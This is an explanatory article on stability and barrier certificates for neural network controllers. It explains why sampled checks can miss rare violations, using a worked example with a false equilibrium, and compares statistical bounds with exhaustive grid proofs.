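# Sampled checks and formal proofs of stability certificates for learned controllers

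## Stability certificates for learned controllers

A stability certificate is a function of a system's state that an engineer can use to prove that the system will settle at a target under its controller. A related function, the barrier certificate, is used to prove that the system will avoid states defined as dangerous. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the method in 1892, and for most of its history engineers applied it to controllers they had derived by hand. Many controllers are now neural networks, and the certificate is often a second network. This worsens an old difficulty, because a certificate must hold at every one of the infinitely many states in a region, while training and testing cover only finitely many.

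### States, dynamics and closed loops

The state of a system is a list of numbers, x, that captures everything about its present that affects its future. A pendulum's state is its angle and angular speed. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small car on a race track. The car's state has five numbers, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. In continuous time the rule is x-dot = f(x, u), where x-dot is the rate of change of the state and u is the control input, such as a motor torque or an acceleration. In discrete time f(x, u) is the next state.

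A controller is a function π that computes the input from the state, u = π(x). The system and controller together form the closed loop, which follows g(x) = f(x, π(x)), and its motion depends only on the present state. A certificate applies to one particular closed loop, so after retraining the controller, the old certificate proves nothing about the new closed loop until it is checked again.

In a learned controller, π is a neural network whose weights come from training, for instance by imitating an expert or by trial and error. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, traces the use of networks in control back to the 1960s and describes the standard construction. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The most common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive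 numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network therefore divides the state space into flat-sided pieces, and on each piece its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. We cannot necessarily infer much about the network's behavior on one piece from its behavior on a neighboring one.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual criticisms of learned controllers: people cannot easily interpret them, they generalise badly to situations unlike their training data, and small malicious changes to the input can mislead them. Everett adds a problem specific to feedback. The network's output affects its next input, so any uncertainty about the output compounds over time.

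### The Lyapunov conditions

The idea is easiest to see in a pendulum with friction, which *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) uses to introduce the subject. In practice, nobody has a closed formula for how the angle changes over time, but the total energy, kinetic plus potential, is easy to write down. Its derivative along the motion can be found without solving for the motion, and equals minus the friction coefficient times the square of the angular speed. This is never positive, so the energy never increases, and the pendulum ends up at rest.

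Lyapunov's method replaces energy with any function that behaves in the same way. Place the target state at the origin, and let D be a region around it. A function V is a Lyapunov function on D if

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D;
- V-dot(x) = ∇V(x) · g(x) < 0 for every x in D except the origin.

Here ∇V is the gradient of V, the vector of its slopes in each coordinate. Its dot product with the velocity g(x) is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The last line is the decrease condition. In discrete time, g(x) is the next state rather than a velocity, so the condition becomes V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0.

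Small changes to the inequality change what follows from it. Some papers require the stronger condition V-dot ≤ −κV, with κ positive, which makes V shrink at least as fast as e^(−κt). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) builds its tutorial on this version. If V-dot is merely never positive, motions that start close to the target stay close to it but need not converge to it. The pendulum's energy meets only this weaker condition, because at the top of each swing the pendulum is momentarily still and loses no energy. Tedrake needs a further theorem, due to LaSalle, to show that the pendulum cannot stay in such a state unless it is already at rest for good.

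A valid V proves that a system is stable, but a system can be stable even when a candidate V fails. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, illustrate this with a two-dimensional system whose motions all converge to the origin, although it has no polynomial Lyapunov function. They tried a ReLU network with eight neurons as V. It divided the square of states into sixteen pieces and violated the conditions on ten of them. The remedy was to train the network further.

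### The region of attraction

Stability near the target is seldom enough, because engineers also want to know how far away the system can start and still come back. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target, and its exact shape usually cannot be determined. A Lyapunov function V gives a guaranteed part of this region as a sublevel set, which contains all states with V(x) ≤ ρ for some level ρ. Since V decreases along every trajectory, a trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it.

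The sublevel set has to be bounded and lie inside the region D where the inequalities hold. If part of it extends outside D, a trajectory can leave D while V is still decreasing and reach states where the inequalities have not been checked.

Tedrake works through a one-dimensional example, x-dot = −x + x³, with V = x²/2. Then V-dot = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for every nonzero x strictly between −1 and 1. So every sublevel set of V with a level below 1/2 lies in the origin's region of attraction, and together these sets cover the interval between −1 and 1. That interval is the entire region of attraction, because −1 and 1 are also equilibria.

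In discrete time, the state can jump out of D without touching its boundary. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) therefore encloses D in a larger set that contains every state reachable from D in one step. The upper limit for ρ is the smallest value of V on the strip between the two sets. If a state in D is below that level, V is lower still at the next state. No state in the strip has a V that low, so the next state is also in D. Li and colleagues instead include "the next state lies in the box" in the condition they test. For continuous time, they require that the motion never point outward on any part of the box's faces that the sublevel set reaches. This allows a larger ρ, because the box's faces then bound the region wherever the sublevel set reaches them.

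### The barrier conditions

Safety calls for a different function. Suppose that the system starts somewhere in a set of initial states and must never enter a set of unsafe ones. A barrier certificate B satisfies, in the form that Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use,

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state;
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state;
- ∇B(x) · g(x) > 0 for every state in the region with B(x) = 0.

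On any motion from a starting state to an unsafe one, B would have to fall through zero, but at zero B can only rise. A discrete-time system can jump over the zero level, so for such a system the last condition becomes that B(g(x)) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0. As with Lyapunov functions, the guarantee covers a motion only while it stays in the region where the conditions hold.

*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, by Prajna and Jadbabaie, brought barrier certificates to safety verification. It uses the opposite sign (B is positive on the unsafe side) and a non-strict inequality, which requires the rate of change of B to be at most zero where B = 0. Taken literally, this condition is too weak. Suppose a point moves steadily to the right, x-dot = 1, and B = x³. The slope of x³ is zero at x = 0, so the condition holds, but the point still crosses the barrier from negative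 to positive. Checking the inequality more carefully would not expose the problem, because the inequality does hold. A strict inequality rules this case out, as does the requirement, stated by Wang and colleagues, that the gradient of B not vanish on the boundary. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a second version that imposes the inequality on the whole region, and the counterexample does not apply to it.

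### What a certificate replaces, and what it leaves to prove

Convergence and safety are properties of trajectories, which are infinitely many and endless. A simulation follows only one trajectory for a finite time. The older way to cover them all was to compute the set of states that the system can reach, which is hard for nonlinear dynamics. A certificate avoids this computation by replacing a condition on whole trajectories with a pointwise condition on states, as Wang and colleagues describe it. Checking the pointwise condition doesn't require solving the dynamics, because it uses only the velocity at each state, which the formula for the closed loop gives.

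Certificates are hard to prove because their conditions must hold at every state in a given set. Cao and colleagues break a single safety claim into four such conditions. In their example, a two-dimensional system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2), with the barrier B = 1 − x₁² − x₂². The proof must show that the controller respects its input limits at every state, that B is non-negative at every starting state, that B is negative throughout the unsafe disc, and that B rises at every point of the circle where it equals zero. Checking a hundred points on the circle would not prove any of these conditions.

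Proving a certificate condition such as "V-dot(x) < 0 for every x in D except the origin" means proving that it has no counterexample, which here would be a state x in D, other than the origin, with V-dot(x) ≥ 0. Some verification tools search for a solution to the formula that describes a counterexample, and others compute guaranteed bounds on V-dot that rule one out.

A proof that a certificate is false is much simpler than a proof that it is true. A single state can refute a certificate, and anybody can confirm the refutation by evaluating a formula at that state, whereas a confirmation has to rule out a violation at every state. Yarbrough and colleagues showed that the verification problem is co-NP-complete for Lyapunov functions that are ReLU networks. Roughly, this means that a false certificate always has a short refutation, while no known method confirms every true one in a time that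 grows only moderately with the size of the network. Even checking whether V is positive away from the origin is this hard. Wang and colleagues therefore warn readers not to assume that something called a "certificate" is quick to check.

In practice, most of the difficulty is in the decrease condition. Designers can often choose a form for V that is positive by construction, but the decrease condition depends on V, the controller and the dynamics together, and two of the three may be neural networks.

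### Numerically valid, statistically supported, formally proven

There is no general method for finding Lyapunov functions, so many researchers train neural networks to represent them. The training procedure samples states from the region, penalises the network wherever it violates a condition, and adjusts the weights until the penalties vanish. A certificate is *numerically valid* if it satisfies its inequalities, to within some tolerance, at every tested state. It may still violate them at other states. Cao and colleagues use such a test as a first filter because it rejects bad candidates with little computation, but they state that passing it "provides no guarantee".

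A certificate is *statistically supported* if it rests on samples and an argument that bounds the likely error of the conclusion drawn from them. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, estimate the largest value of V-dot in the region, put an upper confidence limit on the estimate, and accept the certificate if the limit is below zero. They did this for a system with 500 state variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. They call the result conditional because the confidence level assumes that the sampler has explored the region well enough, which a finite run cannot generally establish. *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2019) offers barrier certificates whose guarantee is also statistical, with an error probability and a confidence level.

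The probability in a statistically supported certificate comes from the random sampling used to check it, and the system itself may be deterministic. This differs from a probability that arises from randomness in the system. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) treats systems subject to random disturbances and derives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set. That bound can itself be proved as a theorem.

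A certificate is *formally proven* when a sound procedure, one that never reports a false statement as proven, has shown that the inequalities hold at every state of a stated region, for a stated model. The proof applies to the model's equations, and whether a real machine obeys them is a separate question. The proof also covers only the stated region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives an example in which the task was to hold an iron ball at a fixed height by magnetic levitation. The solver dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions for a function V over a region of states, and a separate eigenvalue calculation covered the immediate neighbourhood of the target. In a numerical evaluation, V also decreased well beyond the region guaranteed by the theory. The same function can therefore be formally proven on one set of states and numerically valid on a larger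 one.

### A running example

A system simple enough for pencil and paper can carry all of these ideas. Its state x has n coordinates and ranges over the box [−1, 1]^n. The dynamics are x-dot = u, so the controller sets the velocity directly. The target is the origin, and the candidate certificate is the squared Euclidean length,

V(x) = x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ².

It is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, whatever the controller does.

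The intended controller is u = −x, which moves the state straight toward the target. The gradient of V is 2x, so V-dot = 2x · (−x) = −2V(x), and the decrease condition holds at every state except the origin, as required. The largest ball that fits in the box has radius 1, so each sublevel set with ρ below 1 belongs to the region of attraction. The corners of the box lie outside that ball, but the face condition of Li and colleagues covers them. On the face where a coordinate equals 1, its velocity is −1, and on the opposite face it is +1. Both velocities point inward, so the whole box belongs to the region of attraction. V also gives a barrier, B = 1 − V. Wherever B = 0, its rate of change is 2, so a motion that starts inside the unit ball never leaves it.

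The learned controller agrees with the intended one in every coordinate but the first, where it has an additional term:

u₁ = −x₁ + 20 · max(0, 0.05 − d(x)), with d(x) = max over i of |xᵢ − cᵢ| and c = (0.5, 0, …, 0).

Here d(x) is the largest absolute difference between corresponding coordinates of x and the point c. The additional term is zero unless x lies in a cube of side 0.1 centred on c. Inside the cube, the term grows steadily towards the centre, where it reaches 1. It is zero at the origin, so the target is still an equilibrium.

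The term was made by hand, not trained, but a small ReLU network can represent this controller exactly. A first layer of 2n units computes max(0, xᵢ − cᵢ) and max(0, cᵢ − xᵢ) for each coordinate. Their sum is |xᵢ − cᵢ|, and their difference is xᵢ − cᵢ, from which the output layer recovers −xᵢ. The next layers find the largest of the n distances by comparing them in pairs with the identity max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). Another unit then computes max(0, 0.05 − d), which the output layer multiplies by 20. The network needs three hidden layers when n = 2 and six when n = 10.

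For this closed loop the rate of change of V is

V-dot(x) = −2V(x) + 40 · x₁ · max(0, 0.05 − d(x)).

Outside the cube, the second term is zero, so the formula is the same as for the intended controller. Near c, the second term is larger than the first, so V increases there and is not a Lyapunov function for the learned controller on this box.

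## Why a certificate can pass every sample and still be false

The learned controller in the running example breaks the decrease condition by a wide margin at the point c. There, V equals 0.25 and the additional term contributes 40 · 0.5 · 0.05 = 1, so V-dot(c) = −0.5 + 1 = +0.5. But a random test is very unlikely to pick a state near c.

### The size of the violating region

V-dot is non-negative where 20 · x₁ · (0.05 − d(x)) ≥ V(x). Near c, x₁ is about 0.5 and V is about 0.25, so the condition becomes d(x) ≤ 0.025. The violating states therefore fill roughly a cube of half-side 0.025 centred on c. The cube's side is 0.05 and the box's side is 2, so the cube fills a fraction 0.025ⁿ of the box.

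Suppose an engineer draws a million states uniformly from the box. The expected number that land in the violating region is about 625 for n = 2, 0.39 for n = 4 and 0.00024 for n = 6. In two dimensions, the test is almost certain to find a violation. The probability that all million samples miss the region is 0.68 in four dimensions and 0.9998 in six. For n = 10, the engineer would need about 10¹⁶ samples to expect one in the region.

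The chance that random sampling finds the violation depends on the volume of the region where the condition fails, not on how badly it fails there. Volume and severity are connected only through the slope of V-dot, which has to climb by about 20 per unit of distance to reach +0.5 inside so small a cube. An engineer who could rule out slopes that steep could then use a fine enough grid to rule out the violation, but random samples alone do not rule out such slopes.

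### The false equilibrium

A violation in a fraction 0.025ⁿ of the box might seem harmless. Here it is not, because the closed loop has a second resting place. On the first axis, between 0.5 and 0.55, the first coordinate obeys x₁-dot = 11 − 21x₁. This is zero at x₁ = 11/21, about 0.524, positive just below and negative just above. The other coordinates shrink towards zero whatever the additional term does. So the state (11/21, 0, …, 0) is a stable equilibrium, and the system never leaves it for the target. (There is also an unstable equilibrium at x₁ = 9/19, on the other side of c.)

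Far more states end up at the false equilibrium than violate the decrease condition. Outside the cube where the additional term acts, every motion follows a straight line towards the origin. A motion that starts on the far side of the cube and heads for the middle of its outer face enters the cube and stops there. Solving the equations inside the cube shows that a motion ends at the false equilibrium if it starts with x₁ at least 0.55 and every other coordinate smaller in size than about 0.075 · x₁. These starting states form a cone that widens from the cube to the face of the box.

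Of a million random starting states, about 13,000 lie in the cone for n = 2, 50 for n = 4 and 0.2 for n = 6. These counts are roughly 20, 125 and 800 times the number of states that land directly in the violating region. Simulated trajectories may therefore find the violation sooner than pointwise checks, since the dynamics carry distant states into that small region.

Each simulated trajectory takes many evaluations, which reduces simulation's advantage. If a trajectory needs a hundred steps, a million evaluations are enough for 10,000 trajectories. On average, about 130 of these start in the cone in two dimensions, 0.5 in four and 0.002 in six. For the same number of evaluations, pointwise checks are then more effective in two dimensions, the two methods are about even in four, and simulation is about eight times better in six, though it would still almost certainly miss the cone.

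The engineer also has to check the right condition. On a trajectory that comes in close to the first axis, V falls at every moment but levels off at (11/21)², about 0.27, instead of going to zero. A program that checks only the sign of V-dot along simulated trajectories would pass this one. Checking whether the state has reached the target, or testing the stronger condition V-dot ≤ −κV, would reveal the failure.

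### Other ways to miss a violation

Small volume is the simplest explanation for a missed violation, but several habits of training and testing make misses likelier.

A false certificate can pass every sample when the test samples come from the distribution used for training. For n = 6, a training set of a million uniform samples almost certainly contains no violating state, so training has nothing to correct. A fresh million from the same distribution will almost certainly contain none either, but that is evidence only that violations are rare under that sampler. In use, the closed loop determines which states occur, and it may spend most of its time in regions the sampler rarely covers. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, give incomplete coverage and the mismatch between simulation and reality as reasons why a barrier condition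 may fail globally while appearing to hold on the training data.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines a related problem in simulators that had passed a test of agreement with randomly sampled runs of the true system. If a critical event occurs in a random run with probability r, N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. In one set-up, the event was a cart hitting a wall that the simulator left out. At the rarest setting, r was 0.0024, so a hundred runs would all miss the wall with probability 0.79. A planner using this simulator drove the cart into the wall in every episode because the simulator had a large reward on the other side. Aguilar Martín also proved that the test was informative about one region of states and actions, but only 1.9% of the planner's queries fell in it. The same formula gives the probability that independent samples miss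 a rare region where a certificate is false, and the system may likewise visit states that the samples did not cover.

Engineers also rely on gradient search, often called projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts from a random state and repeatedly steps in the direction in which V-dot increases fastest, staying inside the box. It usually finds violations much faster than sampling, but it can stop at a local optimum. In the running example, V-dot is −2V outside the cube and increases fastest straight towards the origin, where it reaches a local maximum of zero and the search ends without a counterexample. The search succeeds only if its path runs through the cube and its steps are short enough to land inside. For n = 6, roughly one random start in 700,000 lies beyond the cube on such a path.

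In general, no fast search can rule out violations that the samples missed. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) notes that finding violations requires globally minimizing a highly nonconvex function, which is NP-hard. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) found PGD counterexamples good enough to guide training, but still ran a sound verifier once at the end. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes three checks in order of decreasing rigour: a formal verifier, a PGD search that passes the certificate if it finds no counterexample, and plain sampling. The less rigorous checks scale to larger systems, but the PGD check still failed on the hardest system, which had twelve state variables.

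Uniform samples are also more likely to miss violations at the edge of a region. Only part of a neighbourhood centred on a boundary state lies inside the region, and at the corner of an n-dimensional box that part is 1/2ⁿ of the whole. In six dimensions, a sample is therefore 64 times less likely to hit a violation at a corner than one of the same radius in the interior. For the barrier condition on the surface B = 0, a uniform sample from the region lands exactly on the surface with probability zero, so the tester has to generate boundary states deliberately. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao and colleagues do this when a condition requires it. Their first filter draws 1,500 initial states, 1,500 unsafe states and 2,000 states from the region or its boundary.

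A test's tolerance can hide a violation even when samples land on it. V-dot is zero at the target and usually shrinks with the square of the distance from it. Suppose a test accepts any V-dot below 10⁻⁶, but the closed loop is unstable within 0.001 of the target, where V-dot = +V and V is the squared distance. V-dot then stays below 10⁻⁶ throughout that region, so the test accepts every sample there even though the system is moving away from the target. Without some tolerance, rounding errors would make the test reject good certificates, but the tolerance should shrink along with V.

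### Refuted candidates

*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) reports a case in which a network satisfied every sample and was still wrong. The researchers trained a small network on sampled states, then used an SMT solver to search for a counterexample, a state where the network violated the Lyapunov conditions. The solver found one, so they added it to the training set and retrained. The second network met the conditions at every sample, including the new one, and would have passed a sampled check, but the solver found a different state where it failed. After another round of training, the solver showed that no counterexample remained.

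Yarbrough and colleagues found more counterexamples, 15 in total, for an inverted pendulum with a neural network controller. The candidate V was a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 8, 12 and 12 neurons, trained on samples chosen to cover the region evenly. On each linear piece of V, their verifier ran a quick local search for a violation of the decrease condition, then an exhaustive method if the search found nothing. The counterexamples were spread across the region. This is weaker evidence about sampling than the previous case, because their training penalty stays slightly positive even at states that satisfy the conditions, so finishing a round of training does not show that V satisfied them at every sample.

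Certificates that are not neural networks can also fail in this way. In the *LLM2Cert* experiments, a language model proposed certificates as formulas, and Cao and colleagues left 24 of 105 systems unresolved. In three of the unresolved runs, they evaluated the formula again and confirmed that a candidate violated one of its conditions. These candidates had probably passed the sampling filter, since it comes before the solvers and the proof assistant, but the published breakdown does not show whether they did.

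All of these candidates failed during a search for a better one. They show that a certificate can be false even when sampling finds few or no violations, but they are little evidence of how often published certificates are false. Many published certificates have never been checked by a verifier. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) lists five works on learned controllers, from 2020 to 2023, that used sampling without formal guarantees. One of the five considered verification, but assumed a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast a function can change) that its authors had no practical way to compute.

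### Almost Lyapunov functions

A defender of sampling can reply that requiring a proof of the exact inequality is too strict. If V rises only in a tiny region, the state should pass through it quickly, and V should fall by more before and afterwards than it rises inside. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018) developed this argument into a theorem in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*.

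Their theorem concerns a shell D of states with c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, where c₁ is positive, so D leaves out the target and its surroundings. Fix a rate a > 0 and call a state bad if V-dot ≥ −aV there, meaning that V rises or falls too slowly. Besides some smoothness of V and the dynamics, the theorem has three premises:

- the closed loop is not at rest at any state in D;
- the largest value of V-dot in D is less than a · c₁;
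- each connected piece of the bad set has a volume below a threshold, which depends on the system's speed and on its Lipschitz constants.

Then every motion that starts slightly below the outer level c₂ reaches a level slightly above c₁ within a bounded time and stays below it. V may rise briefly on the way.

The proof uses the volume that a motion sweeps out. V-dot cannot change abruptly, so where it is well above −aV, a small ball of states around the current state is also bad. As the state moves, this ball sweeps out a tube, which must fit entirely inside the bad piece. A system that always moves at some minimum speed fills the available volume quickly, so it must soon leave the bad piece. The second premise limits how much V can increase before then.

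Liu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a two-dimensional system that spirals into the origin, with V equal to the squared distance from it. They disturbed the system inside a disc of radius 0.01 centred on (0.8, 0), and took D to be the ring between radius 0.7 and radius 1, where the slowest speed is 1.4. The disc's area, about 0.00031, is below the threshold of about 0.00039, so all motions in the ring, apart from a thin margin at its outer edge, reach a radius of about 0.704. From there V decreases normally and they converge to the origin. The violation in this example is small, since V rises only within about 0.0001 of the disc's centre, where V-dot peaks at 0.0128. The researchers call the threshold rather conservative.

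The running example fails two of the premises. For the shell to contain the whole cube where the additional term acts, c₁ can be at most 0.45², or about 0.2. With a just under 2, a · c₁ is then at most about 0.4, but V-dot peaks at 0.5, so the second premise fails. If the additional term peaked at 0.8 instead of 1, V-dot would peak at 0.3 and the second premise would hold. The first premise would still fail, because the false equilibrium is in D and the closed loop is at rest there.

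A smaller cube would not help either. If we replace the half-side 0.05 with any smaller r and the factor 20 with 1/r, the additional term still peaks at 1. The first coordinate still decreases just outside the cube and increases at c, so at some point between them on the first axis it stays constant. The system therefore has an equilibrium there for every r, even as the violating volume approaches zero. Liu and colleagues note more generally that the theorem's conclusion fails if an equilibrium lies in the bad set.

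A weaker claim still holds for the example. For n up to 10, V-dot is negative at every state with V ≥ 0.28, so every motion in the box ends up inside a ball of radius about 0.53. But this ball contains both the target and the false equilibrium, so "convergence to a small set" is of little use here.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on how the engineer establishes the premises. Random sampling can support the third because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it gives a reliable upper limit on the fraction of states where the inequality fails. The other two premises and the Lipschitz constants in the threshold concern every state in D, so they raise the original difficulty again. The theorem helps with a system that is known to keep moving, such as the spiral, but with a learned controller, the absence of unwanted equilibria is one of the things most in doubt. *On Almost Lyapunov Functions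 for Systems with Inputs* (Liu and Liberzon, 2019) gives a later version of the theorem, which replaces the limit on the bad region's volume with a limit on the time that any motion can spend there. A motion that ends at the false equilibrium stays in the bad region forever, so it exceeds any such limit. The idea has nevertheless reached learned control. Gao describes "almost-Lyapunov" networks in *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Control*, where they are trained alongside the controller without a model of the system and certified by sampling.

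### Why barriers are less forgiving

The Lyapunov argument depends on the total change in V over a whole motion, so a later decrease can offset a small increase. The argument for a barrier certificate fails if the motion crosses the surface B = 0 even once, whatever B does afterwards.

The location of the violation then matters more than its size. The barrier B = 1 − V from the running example remains valid for the learned controller in every dimension considered here, because the faulty cube is far from the unit sphere. Suppose instead that the system starts within 0.5 of the origin and that every state at a distance of 0.51 or more is unsafe. The natural barrier is then B = 0.25 − V, whose zero surface passes through c. From (0.49, 0, …, 0), the system moves outward, crosses this surface and enters the unsafe set after about 0.05 units of time. For n = 6, the condition fails on about three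 ten-millionths of the surface.

A designer can leave a wider gap between the zero surface and the unsafe set, so that a slight crossing does no harm. But the gap must exceed the largest possible overshoot, and a limit on the overshoot is again a claim about every state near the surface.

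## What finite sampling can prove

A test that finds no violation still supports some exact conclusions. If the engineer drew the states at random, the test gives a statistical bound on how much of the region can violate the conditions. If the engineer also knows how fast V-dot can change, each sample can show that the conditions hold at nearby states, and enough samples can cover the whole region. Only this second method proves the certificate, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

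### A limit on the violating fraction

Suppose a certificate fails on a fraction v of the region, measured by the distribution from which the engineer draws test states. As before, N independent samples all miss the violation with probability (1 − v)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−vN). If v is larger than ln(1/β)/N, this probability is below β. An engineer who sees no violation in N samples can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − β, that

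v ≤ ln(1/β)/N.

For a million samples and a β of one in a million, ln(1/β) is 13.8 and the limit is 1.4 in 100,000.

In four dimensions, the running example's violating region is about 35 times smaller than this limit. When a test finds no violations, the engineer correctly concludes that the violating fraction is below 1.4 in 100,000, but the certificate is still false.

The formula does not depend on n, the number of state variables, so a million samples give the same limit on the violating fraction for 500 variables as for two. But a violating region that fills the same fraction of the box can be much wider when n is large. In the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, whose sides have length 2, a cube that fills 1.4 parts in 100,000 has sides of length 0.12 in four dimensions, 0.65 in ten and 1.79 in a hundred.

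The confidence means that if v exceeds the limit, fewer than one test in a million comes back clean. It is not the probability that a particular certificate is valid after a clean test. That probability also depends on what share of the candidates were valid to begin with, which the samples do not measure.

The engineer also has to choose the certificate before drawing the samples. Someone who tries K candidates on the same samples and keeps one that passes can claim only the limit ln(K/β)/N. For a thousand candidates, the limit rises modestly, to 2.1 in 100,000. But training chooses among infinitely many candidates, so this correction does not cover a certificate fitted to the test samples.

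### The scenario approach

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that draw guarantees from finite data, including the scenario approach, which covers fitted certificates. The engineer writes the certificate as a sum of fixed terms, such as powers and products of the state variables, with adjustable coefficients. The certificate's conditions at each state are then linear in the coefficients, so fitting them to N sampled states is a convex optimisation problem. In a convex problem with k adjustable numbers, at most k of the sampled constraints determine the solution, and deleting any of the others leaves it unchanged. This limits how closely the solution can adapt to the sample.

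The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − β, the fitted certificate violates its conditions on a fraction of at most ε, provided that

Σ (from i = 0 to k − 1) of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing fewer than k violations in N draws when the true fraction is ε. When k = 1, only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, which gives the limit for a certificate fixed in advance.

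*Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula for polynomial barriers, with three unknowns besides the coefficients. For a barrier with ten coefficients, k is 13. A million samples and a β of one in a million then give an ε of 3.8 in 100,000, which is less than three times the ε for a certificate chosen before sampling.

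Neural certificates are not linear in their weights, so the theorem in this form does not apply to them. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020) analyses how well a Lyapunov function fitted by enforcing the decrease condition along recorded trajectories carries over to new ones. Where the fitting problem was convex, the paper used the theory of random convex programs to compute its numerical limits. For a network, the simplest remedy is to train on one set of states, test once on a fresh set, and use the limit for a fixed certificate.

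### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Samari and colleagues treat as closely related, ranks states by a score. Here the score is V-dot, which the engineer computes for N test states. Another state from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so its score exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/(N + 1). If all N test states pass and the next one fails, the failing state must have the highest score, so the probability of this outcome is also at most 1/(N + 1).

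For a million samples, the conformal figure is one in a million. It isn't directly comparable with the scenario limit of 1.4 in 100,000, because it is an average over all the test sets the engineer might have drawn, while the scenario limit applies, with a stated confidence, to the one actually drawn. Samari and colleagues point out that some conformal variants also give guarantees conditional on the test set, and that these resemble the scenario guarantee.

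The ranking argument needs only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the states carries no information. Successive states on one trajectory are not exchangeable.

### What the probability ranges over

The randomness in all these guarantees comes from the choice of test states, so the bound on v applies only to states drawn from the same distribution as the test states.

In the running example, the closed loop itself changes the distribution of states. For n = 4, about 50 in a million motions end at the false equilibrium and stay there, where V-dot is zero. So in the long run, about 50 in a million visited states violate the condition, which is more than three times the limit from the uniform test.

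An engineer can sometimes correct for such a change in distribution. If the new distribution is nowhere more than w times as dense as the old one, the bound on the violating fraction grows by a factor of at most w. No finite w exists here, because the system stays at one point indefinitely.

Another remedy is to draw starting states at random and simulate a whole trajectory from each. The guarantee then bounds the fraction of starting states whose motion fails, so it accounts for the states the closed loop reaches. It still assumes that the starting states in use follow the tester's distribution, and a new payload or a different task can make that assumption false. On real equipment, independent samples also require a separate run for each one. Samari and colleagues describe this as slow, costly and disruptive, so they regard these methods as suited mainly to simulators.

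### From samples to every state

A limit on the slope of V-dot removes the probability altogether. Suppose that V-dot has Lipschitz constant L, so its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose also that every state in the region lies within a distance ρ of some sample (ρ is a distance here, not a level of V), and that V-dot is below −Lρ at every sample. For any state x, let s be the nearest sample. Then

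V-dot(x) ≤ V-dot(s) + Lρ < 0.

The decrease condition therefore holds at every state in the region. It no longer matters which states the system visits, or how often.

The argument does not work at or near the target, because V-dot is zero at the target and no sample close to it can be below −Lρ. Engineers exclude a small neighbourhood of the target and analyse that region separately, for example with the eigenvalue calculation mentioned earlier.

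For the running example, let the distance between two states be their largest coordinate difference. L is then about 25 for n up to 6. With ρ = 0.01, V-dot must be below −0.25 at every sample. But some sample lies within 0.01 of c, where V-dot is +0.5, so V-dot at that sample is at least +0.25. The grid therefore refutes the certificate in each of these dimensions.

A valid certificate can also fail the test. With the intended controller and n = 4, V-dot = −2V and L is 16, so V-dot must be below −0.16 at every sample. It isn't at samples within about 0.28 of the target, so the result is inconclusive and the engineer needs a finer grid there. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) proves that refinement eventually succeeds if V satisfies the decrease condition on a closed and bounded region that excludes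 the target, because some finite set of samples is then dense enough to prove the condition holds.

### The cost of a grid

To come within 0.01 of every state in [−1, 1]ⁿ, a grid needs 100 points along each axis, or 100ⁿ in all.

| State variables | Grid points | Time at a billion evaluations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 116 days |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | about 3,200 years |

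If L is defined using Euclidean distance, the count is higher, because the corners of a grid cell are then √n times as far from its centre as the middles of its faces.

If L is all that is known about V-dot in advance, no other choice of points needs fewer samples than the grid. A standard argument from the theory of global optimisation shows why. Suppose that V-dot is −m at every sample and that some state lies farther than m/L from all of them. V-dot could then rise above zero at that state and fall back to −m before reaching any sample, with a slope no steeper than L. The measurements would be the same with or without this peak, so a method cannot accept the certificate until every state is within m/L of a sample. Each sample covers a cube of side 2m/L, and the box has side 2, so it needs at least (L/m)ⁿ samples. For m/L = 0.01 this is 100ⁿ, the same number as in the grid.

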